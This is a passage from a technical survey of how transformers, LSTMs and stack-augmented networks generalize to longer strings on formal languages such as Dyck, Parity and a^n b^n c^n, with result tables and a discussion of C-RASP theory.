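These networks had no positional encoding, so their only information about order came from masking, which stops each position from attending to later ones. The next table compares them with networks that had absolute encodings, which mark each position, or relative encodings, which mark the distance between positions. All scored 100% within the training range. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of strings correct at up to twice the training length, and the second is the percentage at two to three times that length.

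| Language | No encoding | Absolute | Relative | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck, two types | 100, 93.0 | 85.2, 63.3 | 51.6, 3.8 | 100, 100 |
| Boolean expressions, three operators | 100, 99.8 | 90.6, 51.3 | 96.0, 68.4 | 100, 99.7 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 100, 100 | 62.1, 5.3 | 31.3, 22.0 | 100, 97.8 |

The training strings had up to 50 symbols for the first two languages and up to 150 for a^n b^n c^n. The longest test strings were three times as long, at 150 and 450 symbols. Each score in the table is the mean of the five best hyperparameter settings, so it reflects careful tuning rather than a typical run.

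A single average also cannot leave out earlier symbols. In a version of Dyck-1 with a reset symbol, only the brackets after the reset have to balance, but in one layer, moving the reset symbol doesn't change the final average. One-layer networks without a positional encoding got 38.9% of longer strings right, and two-layer networks got 99.2%.

Newer experiments confirm that transformers can count beyond their training lengths, but less reliably than these scores suggest. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports at least 93.8% accuracy on longer strings for a family of counting languages and at least 96.8% for a family based on Majority. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tests Majority at about ten times the training length. Mean accuracy over 20 runs was 83.8% after training on strings of up to 11 symbols, 91.3% for up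 to 21 and 82.6% for up to 51, so accuracy did not rise steadily with training length. As with recurrent counters, small errors rarely change the answer on Majority.

Dyck-1 requires more precision, because the network has to distinguish one open bracket from none. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers on strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs and tested them on up to 256 pairs. They tried nine positional encodings with three network sizes, and ran each of the 27 combinations five times. To pass, a network had to get at least 90% of strings entirely right at every length tested.

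On Dyck-1 with no depth limit, the only run that passed used a start-of-string marker and no positional encoding. This is close to the averaging design, which can also be written as a program in C-RASP, a small language of counting operations.

The longer tests may explain part of the difference from the 2020 results. One open bracket changes the average by 0.007 at 150 symbols but by only 0.002 at 512. Random strings of 256 pairs also reach a depth of about 27 on average, versus about 9 for 32 pairs. Number formats could contribute too. Altabaa and colleagues trained partly in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.008 apart, so a change of 0.002 to an entry near 1 would be lost to rounding. Their experiments do not separate these possible causes.

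### Regular languages

Transformers that can count brackets still fail on some languages that need no counter, such as (aa)*, the strings made up of an even number of a's. Without a positional encoding, every position averages over identical values, so the output is the same after every a. The network therefore cannot distinguish odd lengths from even ones, even within the training range.

A learned encoding has a separate trained vector for each position. Using this encoding, the network in the study by Bhattamishra and colleagues got every (aa)* string of up to 500 symbols right, but none of those with 502 to 600 symbols. The learned vectors alternated between odd and even positions, but only at positions that occurred in training. With a hand-built alternating encoding, the network also got every longer string right. The same encoding failed completely on (aaaa)*, where the pattern has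 to repeat every four positions.

Bounded-depth Dyck was difficult for a related reason. With a depth limit of two, another opening bracket may follow `(` but not `((`. A network without a positional encoding produces the same output after both. Adding a start marker lets the network distinguish the two, because the marker receives half of the uniform attention weight after one bracket and a third after two.

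Networks with positional encodings could tell the two apart, but they did not generalize to longer strings. Their accuracy was 74.6% in the training range of up to 100 symbols and 3.1% on strings of up to 200. On Parity, it fell from 68.7% to zero.

Parity is still hard for transformers in recent work, as it was in the experiments of Delétang and colleagues. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports that transformers did not generalize on its parity languages. The transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on Parity failed even at the training length. Trained on 65,536 eight-bit examples, they scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on a sample of those same examples, where guessing gives 50%.

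### Bounded-depth Dyck

Yao and colleagues had more success. They trained transformers on Dyck strings with eight bracket types, a depth limit of ten and up to 700 symbols, then tested them on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols. Networks with at least two layers were nearly perfect within the training range, whether they used learned, sinusoidal or scalar position encodings. On the longer strings, only those with the scalar encoding stayed nearly perfect.

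The scalar encoding is a single number, the position divided by 6,000, stored separately from the symbol's vector. It reaches 0.12 in training and 0.23 in the longest test strings. The values above 0.12 are also new, but they still increase linearly with position.

They then tried 2, 8, 32 and 128 bracket types with depth limits of 3, 5, 10 and 15. For every combination, two-layer transformers with the scalar encoding scored over 99.9% on strings within the training length range and over 94% on longer strings. One-layer LSTMs with the same limit of 50 memory units scored below 80% on the largest languages, such as 128 types with a depth limit of 15.

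These accuracies are for predicting the type of each closing bracket, which is more lenient than scoring whole strings. They also don't measure whether the network rules out opening brackets at the depth limit.

Altabaa and colleagues (2026) used the stricter whole-string score, which does test the depth limit. With a limit of four, their transformers solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every length tested, up to 256 pairs, when trained and tested at the same length. None of those trained on up to 32 pairs passed at 256. Since the languages were learnable at that length, the change in length caused the failure. This does not contradict the earlier result, because this experiment tested at eight times the training length instead of twice, and none of its nine encodings was the scalar one.

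### Counting under different positional encodings

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tried to separate two difficulties in longer strings, unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar counts. During training they started the position numbers at a random point, so that the network learned encodings for all the positions in the test. They then tested three kinds of counting with five encodings:

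- **Running count:** The network reads a starting number such as 10 and then a row of a's, and outputs 11, 12, 13 and so on. Training uses up to 50 a's and testing uses 51 to 100. The starting numbers let the network learn outputs up to 100 without ever reading more than 50 a's.
- **Count modulo 10:** The network outputs only the last digit of the count, so no output is new.
- **Selective count:** The string mixes ten different symbols, and at each one the network outputs how often that symbol has appeared. Strings get longer in the test, but no symbol appears more than ten times.

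The table gives the percentage accuracy of four-layer networks at positions beyond the training length, first for the best of five runs and then for the median. Before attention compares two vectors, rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each one by an angle that depends on its position.

| Task | None | Sinusoidal | Learned | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running count | 46, 39 | 49, 37 | 52, 27 | 99, 97 | 84, 31 |
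| Count modulo 10 | 12, 12 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 12, 12 | 12, 10 |
| Selective count | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 53, 48 | 98, 95 |

No encoding did well on all three tasks, while one-layer LSTMs scored 100% on each. These are best-case scores for every network, because Chang and Bisk reported the training checkpoint that did best on the test.

According to Chang and Bisk, the network can count perfectly modulo 10 without averaging, by finding the first symbol and subtracting its position from the current one, modulo 10. This works only for position numbers covered in training. Rotary encoding cannot support this method because it changes the attention weights but not the values that attention averages. In a row of identical a's, those values are all the same, so any weighting gives the same result.

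The suggested mechanism for the selective count is closer to bracket counting. The network attends to earlier copies of the current symbol and to the first symbol in the string. This gives it k/n and 1/n, where k is the required count, and a later layer computes k from the two. The positions of the earlier copies don't affect the count, but rotary encoding makes position hard to ignore because it favours recent symbols.

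Rotary encoding's success with the running count did not extend to much longer strings. Networks trained on 50 a's scored 98.9% when tested on up to 100, but 22.1% on up to 200. Chang and Bisk had adjusted the range of position numbers to suit the longer test. They conclude that unfamiliar counts remain an obstacle even when the positions are familiar.

Altabaa and colleagues also found that no single positional encoding suits every task. Networks with sinusoidal encodings generalized when they had to look up a symbol at a stated position, while those with relative encodings generalized when they had to find the symbol after an earlier match. Only networks without a positional encoding generalized on Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting depth.

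### Why unfamiliar positions cause errors

Training adjusts a network's weights only for the position values that occur in the training strings. A new value changes the attention scores, and the scores determine how much each symbol contributes to the average. The next layer then receives an average outside the range on which it was trained. The encodings differ in how the new values arise:

| Encoding | What changes on longer strings |
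|---|---|
| None | No new position values, but the averages get smaller |
| Learned | New positions have untrained vectors |
| Sinusoidal | Waves of different lengths combine in new ways |
| Rotary | Attention compares symbols at new distances |
| Scalar | The number rises beyond its training range along the same line |
| Shifted | Training covers the position numbers, but larger counts are still new |
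| Randomized | Training covers the position numbers, but the gaps between them vary |

Sinusoidal position encodings can produce values on longer strings that never occurred in training, even though every entry stays between −1 and 1. This happens when a wave is too slow to complete a cycle within the training lengths. For example, a sine wave with a period of about 63,000 positions reaches 0.07 at position 700 and 0.14 at position 1,400.

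Randomized encodings label the symbols of a string with increasing numbers drawn at random from a large range. Chang and Bisk found that they did much worse than random shifts. A plausible reason is that subtracting the first position from the current one still gives the number of symbols in between after a shift, but not when the gaps between positions are random.

A small error in the attention weights is enough to make the count wrong. If a string has 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, and unfamiliar positions give the closing brackets 1% more weight, the average is about −0.005 instead of zero. That is the same average as for a string with five extra closing brackets.

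Even without positional encoding, longer strings can change the range of a transformer's activations. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) shows that averages over independent random symbols vary less as strings get longer. Their spread is roughly proportional to one over the square root of length, so it is about 4.5 times smaller at 1,000 symbols than at 50. Later layers, trained on the wider spread of shorter strings, then receive inputs clustered closer to the mean.

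Li and colleagues tested one-layer networks without positional encodings on retrieval tasks in which order did not matter. Networks trained on up to 16 symbols found the largest item with 99.6% accuracy at length 16, but only 78.0% at 1,024 and 20.8% at 16,384. Adding layer normalization after attention raised accuracy at the two longer lengths to 81.0% and 22.6%, so correcting the overall scale solved only a small part of the problem.

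The effect on counting depends on the language. In random Dyck-1 strings, depth typically grows with the square root of length, so depth divided by length shrinks at about the same rate as the spread in those experiments. In a^n b^n, the average is 1 after the a's and falls to 0 by the end, whatever n is. Longer strings only reduce the difference between the average with one b left and the average with none left.

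### Collapse and drift

Some errors in an averaging transformer behave like drift in a recurrent counter. Suppose opening brackets have the value 1 and closing brackets −0.99. A recurrent counter adds these values, so its error grows with length and reaches one whole bracket after 100 pairs. A transformer averages them, so its error stays at 0.005 for any number of pairs, but one bracket's contribution to the average shrinks as the string grows. After 100 pairs, or 200 symbols, one bracket contributes 0.005, so the transformer's error also equals one bracket.

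Unfamiliar positions can make a transformer fail much sooner. With absolute position encodings, accuracy on a^n b^n c^n fell from 100% to 62.1% and then 5.3% as the strings grew to three times the training length. By contrast, the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n counted correctly to more than twice its training range, and its first errors were miscounts by one. An LSTM applies the same update at every step and uses no position encodings, so longer strings don't introduce unfamiliar position values.

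Errors also spread differently in recurrent networks and transformers, which whole-string scores don't show. A recurrent counter carries an error forward until something resets its state, but a transformer recomputes its average at every position, so it can be wrong at one symbol and right at the next.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can avoid tiny averages by writing down a running count and reading it back. At each step, it adds one to the last number written or subtracts one from it. The written number is exact and does not shrink as the string grows. Producing a count at every position is not enough if the transformer cannot read its earlier counts. The networks that Chang and Bisk trained produced such counts but did not receive their earlier answers as input.

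Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained language models a description of each task and three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, no model passed Majority or Parity on 128 bits, or Dyck on 128 bracket pairs. GPT-5 (August 2025) passed most tasks at that size with reasoning switched on, including Majority and Parity, but failed on Dyck.

The Dyck failures may come from the answer format. For 128 pairs, the model had to list the permitted next symbols after each of 257 prefixes, and one wrong list made the whole answer wrong. The experiment therefore leaves open whether intermediate steps help with bracket matching, though it shows that they can help with counting.

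## Can theory predict which languages a transformer carries to longer strings?

Theory now predicts many, but not all, of a transformer's successes and failures on longer strings. The best predictor so far is whether the language can be recognized by a program in C-RASP, a small programming language of counting operations. In an experiment built around its assumptions, this criterion predicted almost perfectly which of 125 regular languages transformers would carry to longer strings. In a broader test, it was right on 13 of 16 tasks, and its errors included the bounded-depth Dyck languages.

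### Programs made of counts

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced C-RASP, a counting version of RASP. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in 2021 as a programming language for describing what transformers compute. A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines with no loops. Each line gives either a count or a yes/no answer at every position in the string. A line can test the current symbol, combine yes/no answers from earlier lines, or count the positions so far where an earlier line is true. It can also add, subtract or compare counts.

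The program for Dyck-1 has seven lines. The table gives the value of each line at the four positions of a balanced string and an unbalanced one:

| Line | `(())` | `())(` |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of ( so far | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2. Number of ) so far | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| 3. Violation: is line 2 greater than line 1? | no, no, no, no | no, no, yes, no |
| 4. Number of violations so far | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
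| 5. Matched: is line 4 zero? | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no, no |
| 6. Balanced: are lines 1 and 2 equal? | no, no, no, yes | no, yes, no, yes |
| 7. Accept: are lines 5 and 6 both true? | no, no, no, yes | no, yes, no, no |

The value of the last line at the last position determines whether the string is accepted. The string `())(` has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it passes line 6, but line 4 records the violation at the third symbol.

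Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer that works at all lengths without positional encodings. Each counting line becomes an attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far, as in the averaging design for Dyck-1. A program can also use counts to check order. For a^n b^n c^n, it checks that the number of b's with no c before them equals the total number of b's. It treats the a's in the same way and then compares the three totals.

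C-RASP has no operation for picking out one particular earlier position, such as the most recent bracket that is still open.

### The short-program conjecture

One C-RASP program covers every length, so a network that learned it from short strings would also be right on long ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, had already proposed that this is what happens. They used RASP-L, a different restriction of RASP, which limits numbers to 8 bits and forbids most arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

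- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

They tested four tasks with short programs and three for which they found no short program. In one of the four, the network receives two numbers and counts from one to the other. Networks whose longest training sequences had at least 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 150. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks did not generalize at all, as the third condition implies. On Parity and addition, the networks were no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training.

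Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to help transformers generalize to longer strings on Parity. They labelled each bit and had the network write out the label of each 1, followed by a plus or minus sign for the running parity, so that a short program could compute each step. Most networks trained on inputs of more than 35 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit inputs.

Zhou and colleagues called a task hard when they could not write a short RASP-L program for it. This definition was the weak point, because RASP-L was not defined formally enough for anyone to prove that no such program exists.

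### A guarantee for an ideal learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealized form of training:

1. Choose a maximum length n.
2. Keep only the transformers that give the right output on every string of up to n/2 symbols.
3. Among these, choose one with nearly the lowest penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention based on position alone.
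4. Repeat with a larger n.

Suppose that one idealized transformer can do the task at every length, and that it uses only periodic facts about positions, such as whether a position is even, and local ones, such as which symbol came just before. Then, for large enough n, every transformer that this procedure chooses using strings of up to n/2 symbols is correct on all strings of up to n symbols.

The proof works by elimination. The penalty stays bounded as n grows, so the chosen transformers can implement only finitely many distinct algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, and the procedure can no longer choose that algorithm once the fitted lengths include that string. When the fitted lengths include such a string for every wrong algorithm, the procedure can choose only correct ones.

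Huang and colleagues prove that every C-RASP program meets the theorem's condition. If a program uses no positional information, the guarantee also holds for transformers without positional encoding.

Real training differs from this procedure because it uses a sample of strings instead of all of them and follows gradients instead of finding a near-minimum of the penalty. Standard training also omits the penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary starting weights tend to keep its position term small. The theorem covers transformers with learned absolute encodings or none, but not rotary or relative encodings. It also does not specify how long the training strings must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no computable function of program size bounds this length, even for programs with two levels of counting.

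### Languages inside and outside C-RASP

Membership does not follow the Chomsky hierarchy. Some context-sensitive languages have programs, while some regular languages with two-state automata have none:

| Language | C-RASP without positions | C-RASP with periodic and local facts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, Dyck-1, a^n b^n c^n | Inside | Inside |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Inside | Inside |
| Bounded-depth Dyck | Inside | Inside |
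| `(aa)*`, an even number of a's | Outside | Inside |
| Parity | Outside | Outside |
| Strings of a, b and e whose last letter other than e is b | Outside | Outside |
| Dyck-2 with unlimited depth | Outside | Outside |

Shuffle-Dyck needs only one copy of the Dyck-1 program per bracket type. Dyck-1 with a depth limit of four needs one extra check, that no more than four brackets are ever open at once. A program can recognize `(aa)*` if it has periodic information about positions, because the answer depends only on whether the last position is even. This information does not help with Parity, because the 1s can be anywhere in the string.

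Counting letters is not enough to recognize the language with the letter e. Each e leaves the answer unchanged, so a recognizer has to track whether the last letter other than e was an a or a b, and the total number of each letter does not determine this.

Dyck-2 fails for a reason similar to the one that rules out counter machines. Huang and colleagues prove that if a transformer meets their condition, the information it needs from the first half of a string to process the second half fits into C log N bits, where N is the length of the first half and C is a constant. Those bits can take at most N^C different values, too few for large N to distinguish all 2^N sequences of round and square opening brackets.

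Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages from Bhattamishra and colleagues' suite. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They had found programs for 13 of the regular languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. The test was somewhat generous because they chose each network's settings by its performance on inputs of up to 100 symbols.

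### Two regular languages that look alike

Researchers previously had to work case by case to find a C-RASP program for a regular language or prove that none exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language is in C-RASP without positional information. Its main example compares `(ab+bbaa)*`, whose strings are sequences of the blocks ab and bbaa, with `(ab+aabb)*`, whose blocks are ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to longer strings on `(ab+bbaa)*` but not on `(ab+aabb)*`.

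The contrast shows in the running difference, the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In `(ab+bbaa)*`, the difference goes 1, 0 during ab and −1, −2, −1, 0 during bbaa. Whenever it drops from 0 to −1, it must then drop to −2 exactly once before returning to 0. A program can therefore count the drops from 0 to −1 and from −1 to −2, and check that the two counts are equal each time the difference returns to 0. It must also check that the difference stays between −2 and 1 and ends at 0.

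In `(ab+aabb)*`, the difference rises from 0 to 1 in every block, but the further rise to 2 is optional. Counting the total number of each rise can therefore miss errors. The string aabbaabb belongs to the language and abaababb does not, yet both contain two rises from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 2. In the illegal string, aababb has one rise to 2 too many, but the initial ab has none, so the totals match those of the legal string. A longer run of ab blocks could offset more of these extra rises.

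The problem with the letter e also occurs in the same language, in a less obvious form. It appears in strings that begin with a single a, followed by any sequence of the pieces ba and baab. The running difference is 1 after every piece, but the next letter may be a or b after ba and must be b after baab. Only the latest piece matters, so a recognizer has to remember which of the two came last.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues turn this into a simple test. A regular language is outside C-RASP if it has two pieces with different effects, where repeating either piece changes nothing further and appending more letters to either can give it the other's effect. Regular languages that require counting modulo a number are also outside C-RASP. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. A regular language is in C-RASP exactly when a cascade of bounded counters can recognize it, where each counter's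 steps depend on the current symbol and on the counters before it. The program for `(ab+bbaa)*` has this form. Its first counter is the running difference, and its second is the gap between the two kinds of drop, which is never more than 1 in a correct string.

They then trained transformers to predict the automaton's state after every symbol in 125 regular languages, using 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols for each language. On strings of up to 500 symbols, the networks stayed nearly perfect on languages in C-RASP. On the others, accuracy typically collapsed once strings were slightly longer than those in training. The pattern held with ten times as much data, and also with training on strings of up to 200 symbols from 50 more complex languages.

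The experiment followed the theory closely, using networks without positional encoding and placing a separator after each symbol so that the networks couldn't read the latest symbol directly when predicting. For each language, the main results use the network settings that did best on the longest strings, and report the best of five runs that had fitted the training range. Averages over those five runs show the same division.

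Li and Cotterell reported in 2025 that transformers failed on a wider range of regular languages, including some in C-RASP. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered only three of the disputed languages and trained networks to accept or reject strings. If this training format caused the failures, C-RASP may be a good predictor only when networks receive feedback at every symbol.

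### Counting beyond C-RASP

Transformers can make some comparisons between counts that C-RASP cannot express. C-RASP programs compare sums of counts, such as whether a string has twice as many a's as b's. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers without positional encodings can also compare products of counts, and therefore any polynomials in the counts.

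The construction multiplies by averaging twice. Take the language L_2, in which the number of b's is at most the square of the number of a's, and the string aabbb followed by an end marker:

1. Averaging over the six symbols gives 2/6, the share of a's.
2. Each a keeps this value and every other symbol replaces it with 0. Averaging again gives 4/36, the square of the number of a's divided by 36.
3. The same steps with the b's and the single end marker give 3/36.
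4. Since 4/36 is at least 3/36, the network accepts.

Sälzer and colleagues also prove that C-RASP cannot express L_2. They trained transformers on L_2 and on the versions with first, third, fourth and fifth powers, using 500,000 strings of up to 500 symbols for each language. On strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols, accuracy was between 94% and 97%. They conclude that C-RASP describes only part of what transformers learn efficiently.

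The proof is stronger evidence than the experiment, because simpler rules nearly fit the test strings. With the fifth power, a string of 501 to 1,000 symbols belongs to the language exactly when it has at least four a's, which C-RASP can check. For L_2, the number of a's needed rises only from 22 to 32 over the same range, so a network could score 94% without multiplying, by using a linear rule that is wrong only near the boundary.

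The result also doesn't contradict the theorem of Huang and colleagues, because tasks outside C-RASP, a class known to have the guarantee, may have it too. The two proofs also concern different transformers. Every position attends to the whole string in the construction of Sälzer and colleagues, but only to earlier positions in the transformers that Huang and colleagues study.

### Seven theories against nineteen tasks

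In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories. They used each theory to label 19 tasks as easy or hard, and wrote new proofs where no prediction existed. They checked the labels against three experiments: training and testing at the same length, training on sizes up to 32 and testing on sizes up to 256, and giving the tasks to pretrained language models with reasoning switched off.

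The table shows how many labels matched each experiment. The last row, computed from the experimental results, is the score for labeling every task hard.

| Theory | What it is based on | Same length, of 19 | Longer inputs, of 16 | Language models, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Counts over earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | Attention that selects one position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
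| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | A fixed amount of information passed forward | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits that can also compare totals | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | Machines exchanging messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| None | Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

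Among theories that cover all 16 tasks, only C-RASP beats the blanket guess on longer inputs. No theory beats the blanket guess on language models, which solved only two of the 17 tasks at the largest size. There are so few tasks that changing a single grade can matter. C-RASP's prediction for Dyck-1 with unlimited depth counts as correct because one run out of 135 passed. Without that run, C-RASP would score 12 on longer inputs and the blanket guess would score 11.

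C-RASP's predictions for longer inputs were wrong for three languages. Two were the bounded-depth versions of Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. Both were predicted to be easy, but none of the networks generalized from 32 bracket pairs to 256 on either.

This conflicts with the success of Yang, Veseli and colleagues, whose 125 languages include Dyck-1 with a depth limit of two. Altabaa and colleagues used a limit of four and had networks predict the permitted next symbols instead of the automaton's state. They also ran each configuration five times, while Yang, Veseli and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 attempts to find five networks that fitted the training range. Any of these differences could help explain the conflict, but the failure shows that a short program is not enough for reliable generalization.

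The third error, unlike the first two, was a wrong prediction of failure. It concerned 1-hop induction, in which the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot express this task, yet transformers generalized on it in five of the 27 configurations. C-RASP gives equal weight to every position so far, while real attention can give more weight to positions that match the current symbol.

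A C-RASP program must sometimes be much larger than a transformer that does the same task. For one family of retrieval tasks with size parameter m, a single softmax head provably needs width proportional to m, while a C-RASP program provably needs size at least on the order of 2^m/m.

### What training finds

All seven theories except sensitivity concern what a transformer can express, meaning whether suitable weights exist. Training may still fail to find those weights, in which case C-RASP's predictions can be wrong, or right for the wrong reason.

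C-RASP correctly classifies Parity as hard for transformers, but for the wrong reason. The classification is based on the fact that no C-RASP program computes Parity. But transformers with suitable positional encodings can express Parity, and the networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained could not fit even eight-bit strings. The lack of a C-RASP program concerns what one network can do at every length, so it does not explain a failure at length eight.

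The opposite happened with Dyck-1. The seven-line program proves that suitable weights exist, but the standard network in the same-length experiment, which used rotary encoding, passed only up to 64 pairs. The feedback given during training can also determine whether a transformer learns a task. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers failed to learn to tell whether a graph contains a given edge when they received only the final answer, but could learn to do so with feedback on every edge.

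In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had given a reason to expect such gaps. A small transformer might find a short program by chance, but they expect a large transformer with random starting weights to mix many computations together until one begins to reduce the error. They therefore do not expect a short RASP program to guarantee easy learning.

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) show in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a transformer can keep exact counts of every symbol if its vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has symbols. In their experiments, performance dropped sharply at this threshold. They attribute the drop to numerical instability, which makes the exact algorithm practically unlearnable. Bracket languages use few symbols, so this threshold cannot explain why nearly every run failed on Dyck-1.

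## Does adding a stack or a tape solve the problem?

Adding a stack solves part of the problem. Recurrent networks with a stack can learn to match up to six types of bracket on strings twice as long as those in training, which LSTMs without a stack fail to do. But the network operates its stack with fractional weights, so small errors build up over a string much as they do in a counter. In many training runs, the network never learns to use the stack at all. A tape can make copying easier than a stack does, because a stack returns its contents in reverse order.

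### A stack with fractional operations

In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov use a soft stack, which blends its operations instead of choosing one. At each step the network assigns weights to push, pop and no-operation that add up to one. The new stack is the weighted average of the three stacks that these operations would produce:

- New top = push × new item + pop × old second cell + no-op × old top
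- New cell i = push × old cell i − 1 + pop × old cell i + 1 + no-op × old cell i

The network then reads the top of the stack as extra input at the next step. The table follows the stack on `([])`, first with exact weights and then with a weight of 0.99 on the intended operation and 0.01 on no-operation:

| Symbol read | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended operation | push | push | pop | pop |
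| Top, exact | `(` | `[` | `(` | empty |
| Second cell, exact | empty | `(` | empty | empty |
| Top, soft | 0.99 `(` | 0.99 `[` + 0.01 `(` | 0.97 `(` + 0.01 `[` | 0.02 `(` |
| Second cell, soft | empty | 0.98 `(` | 0.01 `(` | almost empty |

The stack should be empty at the end, but the soft version still holds a 2% trace of the round bracket.

### How softness accumulates

DuSell and Chiang (2023) show in *Stack Attention* that the top of this stack is a weighted sum of the items that every possible sequence of operations would leave there. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its operations. If every correct operation has weight 0.999, the correct sequence has 0.96 of the total weight after 40 operations, 0.90 after 100, 0.61 after 500 and 0.37 after 1,000.

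The effect on the output is smaller than these figures suggest, because some wrong sequences of stack operations still leave the right item on top. Suppose the spare weight of 0.001 goes to no-operation, and a string has 250 opening brackets of mixed types followed by the 250 matching closing brackets. When the last closing bracket arrives, the first opening bracket should be on top. A skipped push and a skipped pop cancel, so that bracket still has about 0.65 of the weight. In a string of 1,000 symbols with the same pattern, it would have about 0.47.

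In a string of side-by-side pairs such as `()[]()[]`, each closing bracket's partner is on top of the stack with weight 0.999, regardless of the string's length. Soft stack operations therefore degrade matching most for brackets that are far from their partners.

Checking that the stack is empty is different, because a pop skipped early in the string can leave an item on the stack permanently. About 0.80 of the weight is on an empty stack after 250 side-by-side pairs, and about 0.82 after one block nested 250 deep. Depth affected the leaking LSTM counter far more, with its error on strings of 1,000 symbols growing from −0.05 to −24.

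Saturation prevents the error, as it does with an LSTM's gates. The network computes the weights with a softmax function. For a weight of 0.999, the intended operation's score must be about 7 higher than the competing operation's. With a difference of about 17, the weight rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. An experimenter can also round the weights to 0 or 1 after training.

### An early pushdown network

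Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993), in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, trained a network with another kind of soft stack. Each stored symbol has a thickness between 0 and 1, and the network pushes or pops a chosen thickness. It reads from the top of the stack down to a total thickness of 1.

For example, suppose the stack holds 0.32 of a, 0.2 of a, 0.7 of b and 0.4 of a, from bottom to top. The network reads 0.4 of a and 0.6 of b. A pop of 0.86 removes the top a and 0.46 of the b, so the next reading is 0.24 of b and 0.52 of a.

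Sun and colleagues first trained this network to accept or reject bracket strings, using 50 examples of up to eight symbols. It classified every string of up to 20 symbols correctly but failed on longer ones, which they attribute to accumulating numerical error. They then rounded its internal states and stack operations to a few fixed values. In a random sample of strings of 50 to 100 symbols, the rounded version correctly classified all those the original had got wrong. This is direct evidence that the network had learned the right procedure but executed it imprecisely. However, the strings contained only one type of bracket, so the network was using the stack as a counter.

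Recognizing palindromes with a marked middle, such as abcba, also requires the order of the stored symbols. After training mainly on strings of up to five symbols, the network made only four errors on all 29,523 strings of up to nine. The error rate looks low because nearly all of these strings are illegal. The network wrongly rejected three of the 16 legal nine-symbol strings.

One of the three was ababcbaba. By the seventh symbol, the layer that should have been all a was 0.65 a and 0.35 b. The network popped only 0.28 of a symbol instead of a whole one, and it ended with 1.08 symbols on a stack that should have been empty. After Sun and colleagues rounded the network, it correctly classified all 21,523,359 strings of up to 15 symbols.

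The network also needed considerable help to learn palindromes. It had extra connections that combined its state, the input and the stack reading. Its training signal identified strings that no later symbols could make legal, so that it could learn to enter a "trap state" as soon as a mismatch appeared.

### Counting with several stacks

Joulin and Mikolov trained their networks to predict counting languages with n below 20 and tested them up to n = 60. The table shows the percentage of values of n for which all the predictable symbols were right, so a network that knew only the training range would score about 33%:

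| Language | LSTM | Ten stacks | Ten stacks, rounded | Five lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n c^n | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33.3 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | 68.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a^n b^(2n) | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a^n b^m c^(n+m) | 100 | 43.3 | 100 | 100 |

Success on a^n b^m c^(n+m) depended on rounding, as it had for Sun and colleagues. A list is closer to a tape, because the network can move left or right along it and insert items.

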